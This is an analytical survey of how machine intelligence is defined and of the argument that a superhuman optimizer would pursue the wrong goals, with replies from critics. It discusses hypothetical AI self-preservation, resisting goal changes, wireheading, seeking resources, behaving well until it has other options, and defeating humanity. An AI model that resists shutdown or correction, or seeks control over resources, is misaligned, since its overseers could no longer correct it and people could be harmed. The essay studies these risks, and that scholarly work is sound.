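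The environment includes the goal, because it determines the rewards. It also includes the agent's body and bank account. The fool with the password therefore gains little on this measure, because the password helps him only in the tiny fraction of environments that contain the right bank.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. Researchers can only approximate it, for example by testing an agent on a sample of environments. Yudkowsky's measure has the same drawback.

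### Rewards, and an agent outside the world

Muehlhauser and Helm accept Legg's informal definition as what they mean by optimization power, but not the formula. They give two reasons in a footnote. (They also direct readers to Legg's 2009 defense of his formula as an alternative to their concept.)

One reason is that the formula covers only agents that seek reward. Muehlhauser and Helm want to include goals about the state of the world, such as a goal that there be more paperclips. An agent that wants reward and an agent that wants paperclips may behave alike while a human hands out reward for each paperclip. If they can take over the reward signal, the first agent will set it to the maximum, which researchers call "wireheading", and may stop making paperclips. The second has no reason to do that, because changing the signal doesn't make any paperclips.

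A reader of the chapter's draft replied that you can substitute "utility" for "reward", and that reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, is a fairly general framework. The forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* similarly asks whether somebody could rewrite the formula with utility functions and perhaps prove the two versions equivalent. The formula is easy to rewrite this way, but the agent then has to do more. It receives a reward as a signal, but with a utility function over states of the world, it has to work out for itself what state the world is in, such as how many paperclips there are.

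Their other reason is that the formula puts the agent outside the physical world. The agent and the environment exchange signals, but the agent's thinking has no physical location and uses no resources. The environment waits while the agent decides, so an agent that spends a billion years on each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves instantly. One of Yudkowsky's readers had argued that a definition needn't mention efficiency, because you can always build it into the goal. That works for resources the environment can track, such as fuel, but under this formula it can't work for thinking time.

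A real machine runs on a computer that somebody can unplug and that the machine itself might damage or improve. The formula does not account for an agent that rewrites its own program or buys a faster processor. This is a serious gap for Muehlhauser and Helm, because they worry about machines that improve themselves. It matters less for comparing two game-playing programs, neither of which can alter its own hardware.

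### An agent with only one preference ordering

Muehlhauser's definition involves a broad range of preference orderings, but the machine he worries about has only one. If his machine, whose goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, were placed in an environment that rewards making coffee, it would make coffee only if that helped with the mathematics. Its score might be close to zero even if it could make excellent coffee, just as a bored child who doesn't try on a puzzle test can score below their ability. Legg and Hutter's formula measures the reward an agent collects, which matches its ability only if the agent is trying to get that reward.

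To measure how well the Riemann machine could make coffee, we have to imagine a version of it whose goal is to make coffee. Some designs make this easy. A chess program usually has one part that searches through possible moves and another that rates the resulting positions. If you reverse the ratings, the same search will find good ways to lose. The score then describes the design, a search mechanism that people can give any goal, rather than the particular program built to win.

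A person has no such slot, and neither does a neural network whose goals, if it has any, are spread through millions of connections. Training the network toward a different goal may also change its abilities, and different training methods may produce different results. "The same agent with another goal" therefore doesn't refer to anything definite, so the agent doesn't have a single score over many goals. A definition that varies the goals while holding the ability fixed also assumes that the two can be separated, which is part of what Goertzel disputes.

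You can also measure an agent's breadth while keeping its final goal fixed, by looking at the instrumental goals it takes on along the way. A machine working on the Riemann hypothesis might need to buy computers, hire mathematicians and repair a power supply. If it does all of these well in unfamiliar surroundings, it has shown breadth. Kasparov's kick would also have served an instrumental goal, since he would still have been trying to win.

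This is closer to what people fear, and it doesn't require imagining other versions of the agent. But it tests only abilities that are useful for the agent's actual goal, so a machine whose only goal was to sit still might never reveal that it could design a bridge.

One of Yudkowsky's readers described a machine that figures out what its user wants and tells her how to get it. Such a machine could do well on a vast range of preference orderings without steering the world toward any of its own. A high score across many goals is evidence of ability, but it doesn't show whether that ability has to come with a fixed goal.

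### No free lunch

A measure that avoids weights by treating all possible problems equally gives every search method the same score. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, in 1997. More precisely, for a finite set of options, any two methods that never check the same option twice do equally well when averaged equally over every possible way of assigning values to the options.

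An example with three boxes in a row, A, B and C, shows why. Each box either contains a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Ruth and Sam may each open two boxes, and each succeeds by finding at least one coin. Ruth opens A and then B. Sam opens A and then C, because he thinks neighboring boxes are probably alike, so if A is empty, B probably is too.

In six of the eight arrangements, the contents change at most once along the row, as in "coin, coin, empty". The contents alternate in the other two, which are "coin, empty, coin" and "empty, coin, empty".

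| Arrangements | Ruth succeeds | Sam succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The six with at most one change | 4 | 5 |
| The two that alternate | 2 | 1 |
| All eight | 6 | 6 |

Sam's reasoning helps in the first group and hurts in the second, and the two effects cancel exactly. When all eight arrangements are equally likely, he learns nothing about B or C from finding A empty, so no cleverer rule can do better.

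You can call Sam the better searcher only if you give more weight to the arrangements where neighbors are alike. That may be reasonable if real boxes are arranged that way. Yudkowsky accepts this limit on his definition. He writes that nearly all possible universes are featureless noise in which no mind could achieve anything, and that people are adapted to fairly simple processes in orderly ones. But "cross-domain" then means "across the domains that matter", and a reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* reasonably asked him which domains those were.

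### How much the weights matter

Legg and Hutter weight each environment by 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. Simpler environments count for more, so learning from experience helps, and the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply. But the choice of weights can change which agent scores higher.

Suppose there are only two environments. Agent X earns 1 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent Y earns 0.4 and 1. If the shortest programs for the environments are 1 and 3 bits long, the weights are 1/2 and 1/8. X scores 0.5 + 0.025 = 0.525 and Y scores 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.325, so X is more intelligent by this measure. If the weights are swapped, X scores 0.125 + 0.1 = 0.225 and Y scores 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, so Y is more intelligent. X leads only if the first environment's weight is more than 4/3 of the second's.

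The weights can change in this way because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. A chess environment is very short to write in a language with a built-in command for chess, but might take thousands of lines in another. This matters because each extra bit of length halves an environment's weight. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes the shortest length by at most the length of a translator program, and mathematicians often regard the difference as harmless because that limit is fixed. But if the translator is 1,000 bits long, an environment's weight could change by a factor of up to 2^1000, which is enough to reverse a ranking.

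In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of language can greatly change an agent's score. Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to choose the actions with the highest expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with these same weights. By construction, AIXI gets the highest possible score as long as the test uses the same weights it does. Leike and Hutter proved that if the test uses a different language, the same AIXI can score close to the minimum. They also proved that any computable policy, however bad, can score close to the maximum in some language.

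An agent that always presses the first button can get a nearly perfect score if the programming language is chosen to suit it. In such a language, the shortest program simulates an environment that gives high reward for as long as the agent presses the first button, and no reward ever again once it presses another. The programs for all other environments are much longer, so nearly all the weight falls on this one. A more curious agent that tries the second button loses almost all the available reward.

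Nobody would choose such a language except to make this point, and a defender of the formula can recommend an ordinary one with no special commands. But ordinary languages also differ, and there is no accepted test for which is most natural. Leike and Hutter concluded that the score is entirely subjective.

The partial ordering that Yudkowsky was prepared to settle for does not avoid the problem. It would rank one agent above another, under any positive weights, if the first did at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent beats another in this way across *all* computable environments, because wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards the first one's choice and punishes the second's. Even ranking a grandmaster above a beginner requires leaving out some possible environments, such as those that reward blunders.

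### Ranking minds on one line

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do. A system's intelligence is more general if it can use information to achieve more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments. But they think this kind of arbitrariness is unavoidable in placing general intelligence on a single linear scale. They quote Goertzel, who wrote in 2015 that it is difficult to place all possible intelligences in a simple hierarchy.

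They ask you to imagine sorting all mental tasks into types, giving each type a weight, and combining a system's results into one number. Its intelligence might be 3.56 according to Model X, but there will always be some Model Y, about as plausible, that gives a very different answer. Even the list of types is open to dispute. Recognizing objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of processing, but it isn't obvious that it belongs on the same scale as solving word puzzles.

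People tend to hide these choices by using themselves as the standard. Humans are good at language and bad at multiplying large numbers, so they treat language as central and arithmetic as a minor skill. Humans also do well in only a few environments. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, moving a person to the deep sea or the middle of the sky would ruin nearly all of that person's plans. If dolphins were the standard, humans could be judged deficient because they can't communicate by echolocation.

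AI systems make the problem worse because their strengths and weaknesses don't come in the combinations people are used to. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this "strange intelligence". Image classifiers can identify objects reliably under a huge range of conditions, then fail when a picture is changed in ways no human eye can detect. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle shows only that the system has a blind spot, as people do with optical illusions. On a single scale, the same mistake would suggest that the system is far below human level. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that tend to go with high scores in people.

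Their argument also applies to predictions of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. Intelligence can only rise exponentially if there is a scale to measure it on, and they don't think there is one.

A defender of a single score can reply that a summary may be useful even though it involves choices. Economists choose the weights in a price index, but inflation is still real. People can measure how strongly different abilities are correlated, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that a single number leaves out more when the correlations are weaker. They expect weak correlations across very different kinds of minds, and they cite the uneven abilities of animals as evidence.

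The defender can also argue that some comparisons hardly depend on the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans by almost any plausible standard. A machine that was better than people at every task people care about would score higher than they do under any weights on those tasks. "Vastly greater than human" could then be true even if nobody could say whether the machine was ten or a thousand times more intelligent.

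This is a good answer for a machine like that, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one will appear. They think people will probably keep some advantages as long as machines work differently from brains. If they are right, whether a machine counts as superhuman will often depend on the weights, as it did for X and Y.

The fear behind Muehlhauser's argument, however, requires only that a machine can achieve its goals when people try to stop it, not that it is superior at everything. You could therefore rank agents by who wins when their goals conflict, which would replace arbitrary weights with the results of actual contests. But this might not produce a consistent ranking either, because A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A.

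A machine with uneven abilities could lose such a contest because of one weakness. Yudkowsky observes that a tiger will follow you if you run and wait below if you climb a tree, but it can't cope with a piece of poisoned meat. A machine might have a similar weakness even if it were far better than people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. It might also win without being good at half the things people can do. To predict the outcome, you would need to know which abilities decide the conflict and how the machine compares with people on those, and an average over all environments doesn't provide that.

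## The case that a superhuman optimizer would want the wrong thing

Suppose somebody builds a machine that gets its way even when people try to stop it. What it would want is a separate question. With the unstated steps filled in, Muehlhauser's argument in the dialogue between Muehlhauser and Goertzel consists of five claims:

1. Machines with vastly more optimization power than humans will arrive. (A prediction.)
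2. Optimization power can serve almost any final goal. (A conceptual claim, about which minds are possible.)
3. What humans want is complex and fragile, and people don't yet know exactly what it is. (Partly a factual claim about people, and partly a judgment about which futures are worth having.)
4. The machine's final goal will therefore almost certainly differ from what humans want. (A prediction.)
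5. The machine will be powerful enough for its goal to decide what happens. (A prediction, with a conceptual argument behind it.)

The conclusion doesn't follow from the list alone, because it also requires a reason to think that the builders' aim is poor. Good archers hit the bullseye even though it is a tiny part of the wall. One participant in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion of a 2009 post by Yudkowsky, compared optimism about AI to faith in a random lottery ticket, because of the "big space, small target, poor aim". The reasons people give for expecting poor aim changed a great deal between 2012 and 2025, much more than the rest of the argument did.

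Muehlhauser applied "almost certainly" only to the claim that the goal would be wrong, but the frightening conclusion requires all five claims to be true. Someone who treats the conceptual claim as settled, and gives each of the other four a 90% chance if the ones before it hold, should give the conclusion about a 66% chance.

### Almost any goal is possible

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the claim about possible minds its usual name, the orthogonality thesis. According to Bostrom, knowing how intelligent a mind is rules out almost no final goal that it could, in principle, have. The name treats intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, where a position on one axis can be paired with any position on the other. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to what Muehlhauser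 means by optimization power.

Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

A highly intelligent machine might not want what is worth wanting, even if it could work out what that is. David Hume thought that beliefs lead to action only when combined with a desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and not be motivated to act on any of them. Bostrom finds this view helpful but doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate people by themselves, a machine might have another desire strong enough to override them, or might be brilliant at planning without ever forming those beliefs.

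He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather be in agony next Tuesday than have a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, and perhaps it is, but the man could still be extremely good at making plans that satisfy it.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares give a more constructive argument in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a person who must sell huge numbers of tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. This person would get good at making cubes and would keep going even though cubes are boring. Another mind could reason about making cubes in the same way, but have no family and take whatever action leads to the most cubes. That mind might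 get top marks in an ethics exam, since it could calculate which action is most moral, but it would still choose the action that leads to the most cubes.

Muehlhauser and Helm chose the word "superoptimizer" because "intelligent" suggests modesty and honesty, which a superoptimizer may lack. They add that it may not be open to moral argument either.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work, states a stronger version. The cube-making mind needn't be twisted or inefficient, because building its reasoning is no harder than working out how to get cubes. *General purpose intelligence*, a forum post, says that to reject orthogonality, a person must believe there is some goal that no efficient real-world program could have, even if a designer with unlimited intelligence, time and resources tried to write one. It is hard to believe that making titanium cubes is such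 a goal.

I think most people would find the orthogonality thesis hard to refute as a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't tell us what anyone will actually build. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply that any particular goal would be easy to install, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for going from "possible" to "likely".

### Complex values, and fragile ones

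Muehlhauser and Helm defend the claim that human values are complex partly with evidence that people don't know their own motives. In one experiment, researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes they secretly swapped it for the other one. Very few of the men noticed the swap, and the rest readily explained a choice they hadn't made. One man praised the woman's smile, although the woman he had chosen looked solemn in her photograph.

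This is good evidence that people can't simply write down what they want. It is weaker evidence that what they want is complicated, since a hidden motive can be simple. Muehlhauser and Helm also cite brain research suggesting that people value things through at least two processes, one based on habit and one on imagined results, and that both keep adjusting with experience. But a complicated mechanism can serve a simple purpose. A participant in the 2009 discussion pointed out that Deep Blue rated chess positions with a formula of about 8,000 parts. If you lost the formula, you could build another just as good because you know the aim is to win at chess.

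Another participant answered that this works only because Deep Blue's programmers cared about winning. If Deep Blue had valued the 8,000 parts for their own sake, losing them would have been a disaster for it, however well its replacement played. People are arguably in that position. Friendship and curiosity may have spread because they helped our ancestors reproduce, but hardly anyone would give them up to have descendants more efficiently.

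In *Value is Fragile*, published on 29 January 2009, Yudkowsky argues that you could get nearly everything right, leave out one thing, and end up with a future that is almost worthless. This is a separate claim from complexity, which alone wouldn't make a small mistake serious. One of his examples is a mind with every human value except boredom, the dislike of repetition. It might find the best possible experience and then replay it until the end of time. In another example, machines make real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of qualities where losing any one would eliminate most of the future's expected value.

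Yudkowsky in effect treats some parts of a future's value as factors in a product, so losing any one of them would reduce the total to zero. If the value were instead a sum of ten equal parts, losing one would remove only a tenth of it. Treating a part as a factor seems right for consciousness, at least to anyone who thinks a universe without experience has no value. It is less obvious for boredom, because a person might think a wonderful experience is still worth having on its billionth repetition.

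Robin Hanson read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed. He asked whether the universe had been very lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that evolution's path looks lucky to us because we judge it by the values it gave us.

Other participants doubted that the claim was precise enough to assess. One wrote that nobody can say how likely a dull future is without defining "dull" and stating how to sample from the possible goals. Legg and Hutter's score has a similar problem because its rankings depend on how much weight each environment gets. In another comment, a participant rated an evolved alien species as highly likely to have something like pleasure and pain, fairly likely to want novelty, and unlikely to have a sense of humor. The same comment rated a machine that maximizes paperclips as moderately likely to have something like pleasure and pain, and unlikely to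 have the other two traits. Someone pointed out that the participant gave no arguments for these ratings.

On the question of whose values have to survive, one participant thought that people differ so much that a future built on a weighted sum of all human moralities would horrify some of them, though it would still be better than a galaxy of paperclips.

### The Golem Genie

In 2012 Muehlhauser and Helm used a thought experiment to argue that a superhuman optimizer would be poorly aimed. An unstoppable genie tells you that it will return in fifty years, and that you must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce precisely throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anybody tells it. Muehlhauser and Helm call it the Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that in some stories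 does exactly what it is told.

The genie has two important properties, superpower and literalness. It can reshape the world by methods no human would expect, and it responds only to precise rules, ignoring what people would regard as common sense.

Suppose you tell the genie to maximize pleasure, as a hedonistic utilitarian might. It needs a definition of pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm report an emerging view among neuroscientists that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain spots in the brain add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. If you define pleasure as this gloss in human brains, the genie could operate on everyone so that lying motionless on the ground feels as good as anything can. If you define it more broadly, as anything that works as a reward signal, the genie doesn't need humans. It could fill the universe with trillions of tiny digital minds, each setting its reward signal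 to the highest number it can.

Suppose you ask the genie to satisfy human desires instead of asking for pleasure, and require that what people want really happens, so that comforting illusions don't count. Some people's desires are inconsistent. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, then whichever drink they get, they would prefer another. Different people's desires also conflict, as when two neighbors each want to be the best chess player in town. The genie could build an elaborate utopia to work around these problems, or it could rewire everybody to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground. Everyone can do that at once, so every desire would be satisfied.

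In both stories the genie does what you asked. Most people are dismayed by the result, which suggests that the request left out something they care about. A hedonist could still insist that the universe of tiny blissful minds is a good one. Muehlhauser and Helm admit they can't show that every moral theory fails. They list over a dozen they had no space to examine and invite readers to consider what the machine would do with each. They are therefore generalizing from a few failures, with some support from the fact that philosophers have been finding counterexamples to each other's theories for more than two thousand years.

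They think the problem might be solvable, and suggest giving the machine the values people would have if they knew more and had the desires they want to have. These values might be simpler and more consistent than our present ones. They also list questions that were still open, including which method to use, whose values to start from and how far different people's values would converge.

### Why a wrong goal would matter

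A machine with a strange goal could still be harmless. If it wanted only to calculate the digits of pi, it might sit in a corner and calculate. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is the main reason for thinking it wouldn't. He argues that some intermediate goals improve an agent's chances for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five, which a pi machine would have reasons to adopt:

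- **Survival.** It can't calculate more digits if somebody switches it off.
- **Keeping its final goal.** If somebody changes the goal to something else, it will stop calculating pi.
- **Greater intelligence.** A better reasoner will find faster ways of calculating.
- **Better technology.** Improved computers produce more digits from the same materials and energy.
- **More resources.** More matter and energy mean more computers.

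On this account, people are both a possible threat to the machine and physical material it could use. The machine might cooperate with them only as long as doing so produced more digits. Bostrom argues that good behavior by such a machine is weak evidence of how it will behave once it has other options.

A modest goal isn't necessarily safer, as the example of the AI that searched the universe for its coin shows. Bostrom gives a similar example of a machine whose goal is to have exactly 32 paperclips, and which keeps using more resources to check its count. Each check helps less than the last, but the machine continues as long as checking uses up nothing that matters to its goal.

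Bostrom gives exceptions to nearly all of this. An agent might change its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. It may not need more intelligence if it has good advisers, and some animals come to need less. The sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain after permanently attaching itself to a rock. An agent may not benefit from expanding if it lacks efficient technology or faces rivals of similar strength.

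Muehlhauser told Goertzel that intelligent systems would pursue goals such as survival and acquiring resources because they make plans instead of following fixed rules, and the plans that work best will include such steps. A superhuman machine would likewise find its way around any rule its builders added to restrain it. Goertzel replied that a "wide range" of goals is much less than nearly all feasible goals, so the thesis doesn't show that the machines people build will behave like this. He was right about the wording, but the reasons for wanting to survive and acquire resources are quite general, and exceptions such as the sea squirt are mostly agents that can't do much with more resources.

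Also, if there are several machines, one machine's goal might not decide everything. A participant in the 2009 discussion accepted that relentlessly pursuing a badly chosen goal would probably make the universe dull, but thought this could happen only if a single agent gained an overwhelming lead. In *Instrumental Convergence*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a group of superhuman AIs could agree to divide the resources among themselves and would then have the same reason to keep newcomers out. Such an agreement wouldn't necessarily make the universe dull, but it would offer humans little protection unless they were already part of it.

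### Goals that nobody chose

In the older versions of the argument, somebody gives the machine its goal. Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, wrote that a superintelligence's original motivations would be up to its designers to specify. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, warned that such a machine "will act as programmed", which might not be what the programmers intended. But companies train today's large AI models rather than writing goals into them, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book is about what that training might produce.

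The book replaces optimization power with two abilities, predicting and steering. For example, a friend driving you to the airport predicts which streets will be busy and steers toward the terminal. The supplement's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* explains why Yudkowsky and Soares treat the two differently.

Predictions can be graded objectively. Suppose an AI thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue and a 20% chance that it is gray. If you reward it with the probability it gave to the actual color, an honest answer earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (The supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) Claiming to be 100% sure of blue earns 0.8 on average, so the AI learns to exaggerate. If you instead use the logarithm of that probability, an honest answer loses 0.72 bits on average, a claim of 90% loses 0.79 on average, and a claim of 100%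 loses infinitely many if the sky is gray. The AI now does best by answering honestly. As AIs improve under this rule, their predictions tend to converge because they are all predicting the same world.

There is no rule for correcting goals as there is for correcting predictions. Two equally skilled generals can want opposite outcomes without either making a mistake that better information would correct. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that more data and computing power may automatically fix an AI's bad predictions but won't fix bad goals. They base this distinction partly on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about utility functions, though whether the theorem shows anything about real minds is disputed.

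They don't claim that a real AI has separate parts for predicting and steering. Predicting well often requires steering. For example, a physicist halfway through building an experiment may find that it needs stronger magnets and have to change the plan. So they don't think anyone can avoid the danger by building a superintelligence that only predicts.

Proponents of this argument compare training with evolution to explain where an AI's goals come from. *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (Hiscott, 2025) describes how a model starts with billions of random numbers, which an automatic process repeatedly adjusts by small amounts to make good outputs more likely. Engineers choose the process, but they can't tell from the resulting numbers what goals the model will pursue. Similarly, natural selection favored human ancestors whose taste for sugar led them to energy-rich food. When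 their descendants learned to make whatever they liked, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy.

An AI might pursue approval the way people pursue sweetness. The supplement's *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* points out that the training data may fit "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" equally well. In Hiscott's example, an AI that gains more control over the world might drug people so they express happiness. An AI's goals could also be stranger than approval. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* predicts that trained minds will care about many odd correlates of the training signal, much as people like ice cream frozen but not melted.

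The change leaves some of the 2012 argument standing and replaces the rest:

| | 2012 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI | Will arrive within a century or two | Leads to disaster *if* anyone builds it |
| Possible goals | Almost any | Almost any |
| Human values | Too complex to write down correctly | Too small a target for training to hit |
| Source of the wrong goal | A flawed specification, followed literally | Training that nobody can direct precisely |
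| Typical wrong goal | Simple, such as paperclips | A large collection of odd preferences |
| Why it matters | The machine seeks resources and security | The same |

The biggest change in the 2025 version of the argument is that it no longer assumes the AI takes instructions literally. The Golem Genie does terrible things because it follows precise rules without common sense. The AI in the 2025 version may fully understand what people meant and still not care. A chatbot's grasp of ordinary requests is therefore evidence against a machine as literal as the genie, but it doesn't refute the newer argument.

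Solving moral philosophy would also help much less with a trained network than with the genie. The genie would carry out the principles you gave it, but a trained network has no place where you can write them. Even with a perfect theory of human values, you would still need a training method that reliably instills those values in the network.

Muehlhauser and Helm had already raised a version of the newer worry in 2012, when they warned that machines learning ethics from examples would learn the wrong lesson. They quote a much-repeated and possibly apocryphal story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks. All the pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognize shadows. The problem took up about a page of their chapter, but it has since become the center of the case.

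Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to be indifferent to people, not to hate them. Most people wish orangutans well, yet humans still destroy their forests to use the land for something else. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". He and Yudkowsky don't claim to know how an AI would defeat humanity, but Hiscott reports that they think even one about as clever as a moderate human genius could do it, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think much faster than people and work without rest.

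Much of the book's case that a superhuman optimizer would want the wrong thing rests on a comparison with evolution, which can be challenged. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a task is more like selective breeding than natural selection. Breeders have a result in mind, look at what they are getting and choose which animals to breed accordingly. They have produced dogs that are gentle with children, as they wanted, but selecting for flat faces has also produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

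## The reply that capability does not settle what an AI will want

You can accept that optimization power is a sensible idea, and that machines will one day have far more of it than people do, and still reject Muehlhauser's conclusion. A test might show that a driver can reach any address in the city faster than anybody else, but it wouldn't show where he is going tonight, whether he is going anywhere, or whether he will change his mind halfway. Similarly, you can't learn which goal a machine has, or whether it has a lasting one, from a score for what it could achieve under many goals.

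Defenders of the argument accept this. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say, as Bostrom does, that the orthogonality thesis doesn't show which goals are easy to give a machine. To predict what a machine will want, you need to know how likely each goal is, given how capable the machine is and how people made it. Defenders and critics disagree about those probabilities.

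### Possible in principle, unlikely in practice

A week before Muehlhauser proposed the term "optimization power", Goertzel told him that the orthogonality thesis might be true, but he didn't see why anyone should care what was possible "in principle". His alternative, the Interdependency Thesis, holds that intelligence and final goals are "in practice highly and subtly interdependent", so that minds at different levels of intelligence have different chances of ending up with any given goal.

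Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals could exist, while Goertzel's is about which ones are common. Similarly, nearly any combination of height and weight is possible, but knowing someone's height still helps you guess their weight.

Goertzel illustrated this reply with the goal of calculating pi, a poor example because pi can clearly occupy an intelligent mind, whatever else is wrong with it as a purpose. Bostrom had written that it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that valued only the digits of pi than one that valued human welfare. Goertzel objected that Bostrom gave no evidence, and that calculating pi doesn't need a superintelligence. He thought a machine built with this goal and connected to the real world would very likely end up with a less idiotic one. A reader of the dialogue answered that people with no built-in drive toward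 pi have happily spent their lives on it, proving theorems about it and building supercomputers to calculate it.

He gave better evidence in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and earthworms, and they also tend to be more compassionate. Humans extend compassion more widely than most other mammals do, which Goertzel puts down to their greater intelligence. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), reports a similar argument about people from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out that very few great scientists and intellectuals supported Nazi Germany. (Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception.)

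These comparisons are all between evolved animals. Mammals also nurse their young, so their warmth may come from raising helpless offspring rather than from intelligence. Muehlhauser and Helm made much the same reply to the claim that criminality falls as IQ rises. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Human Values Are Contingent* that a human arm stops working without blood, but a robot arm doesn't need blood because it has a different design. By analogy, compassion may be part of how humans cooperate without being necessary for every mind that cooperates. Dung also rejects the view that a superintelligence must have good goals, and argues that it rests on a misreading of what defenders of orthogonality mean by independence.

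Even if intelligence and goals are correlated in machines, the correlation might not favor people. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 forum post, argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, those whose goals call for more intelligence and more options tend to win. If there is a common end point, according to the post, it is the pursuit of intelligence itself, "neither human morality nor paperclips". So the Interdependency Thesis could be true and people could still get a machine with the wrong goals. Goertzel did establish that Muehlhauser can't conclude "almost certainly" from the fact that almost any goal is possible.

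Goertzel similarly objected that instrumental convergence covers only a "wide range" of final goals. If Bostrom had written "nearly all feasible" goals and situations, Goertzel would have been more willing to agree that many intelligent agents would pursue means such as survival and resources, but he would have denied that any means are so widely useful. A wide range of goals can still leave out the ones that builders choose. For example, a machine whose goal is to finish a job by Friday and then be switched off has little reason to keep itself running after that.

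He also thought Bostrom was assuming a process like natural selection, in which agents that seek resources outlast those that don't, although careful engineers might create the agents instead. Muehlhauser's point about planning is a good answer, because a machine that plans well will find useful steps without any selection. But it doesn't show how many of the goals people are likely to give a machine are ones that dangerous steps would help achieve.

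### Two meanings of intelligence

Goertzel expected a clever machine to drop a stupid goal but didn't explain why it would. Müller and Cannon offer a reason in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They reduce the argument for existential risk to two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

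They take "intelligence" to mean *general* intelligence, the kind people have, only more of it, in the prediction that superintelligent AI will escape human control. In the orthogonality thesis, they take it to mean *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal, and they describe an increase in this kind as a matter of "optimisation power". You can't combine premises that use a word in two senses, just as you can't prove that no feather is dark because feathers are light and nothing light is dark.

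Müller and Cannon then ask whether instrumental intelligence would be enough for both premises. Programs that play chess and Go at a superhuman level have plenty of it, and they are harmless because they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realize that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame, and they consider it a mark of general intelligence. People can widen the frame further. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

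Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program and list thoughts it might have. In the usual story, it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and conclude that it should kill everyone to improve its chances, but it never thinks "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They can't see why it would be capable of the first thoughts but not the last, and they call the distinction arbitrary.

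The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021). He says that a superintelligent Go player could consider every thought on the list, since people can, but wouldn't have to accept them all. More intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false.

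One thought on the list is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström says its truth depends on what "utility" means. If it means Go games won, killing everyone without affecting the number of wins has zero utility, so the machine is right to reject the claim. If it means pleasure minus suffering, the machine may well agree with the claim, but even if it knew exactly what people want, it would have no reason to care, because its goal is to win at Go.

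This also gives a reason for the usual story's distinction between questions about how to achieve a goal and questions about whether the goal is worthwhile. A Go player that has the goal of winning has a reason to consider whether a power cut would affect the game, because the answer helps it win, but it has no such reason to consider whether winning is worthwhile.

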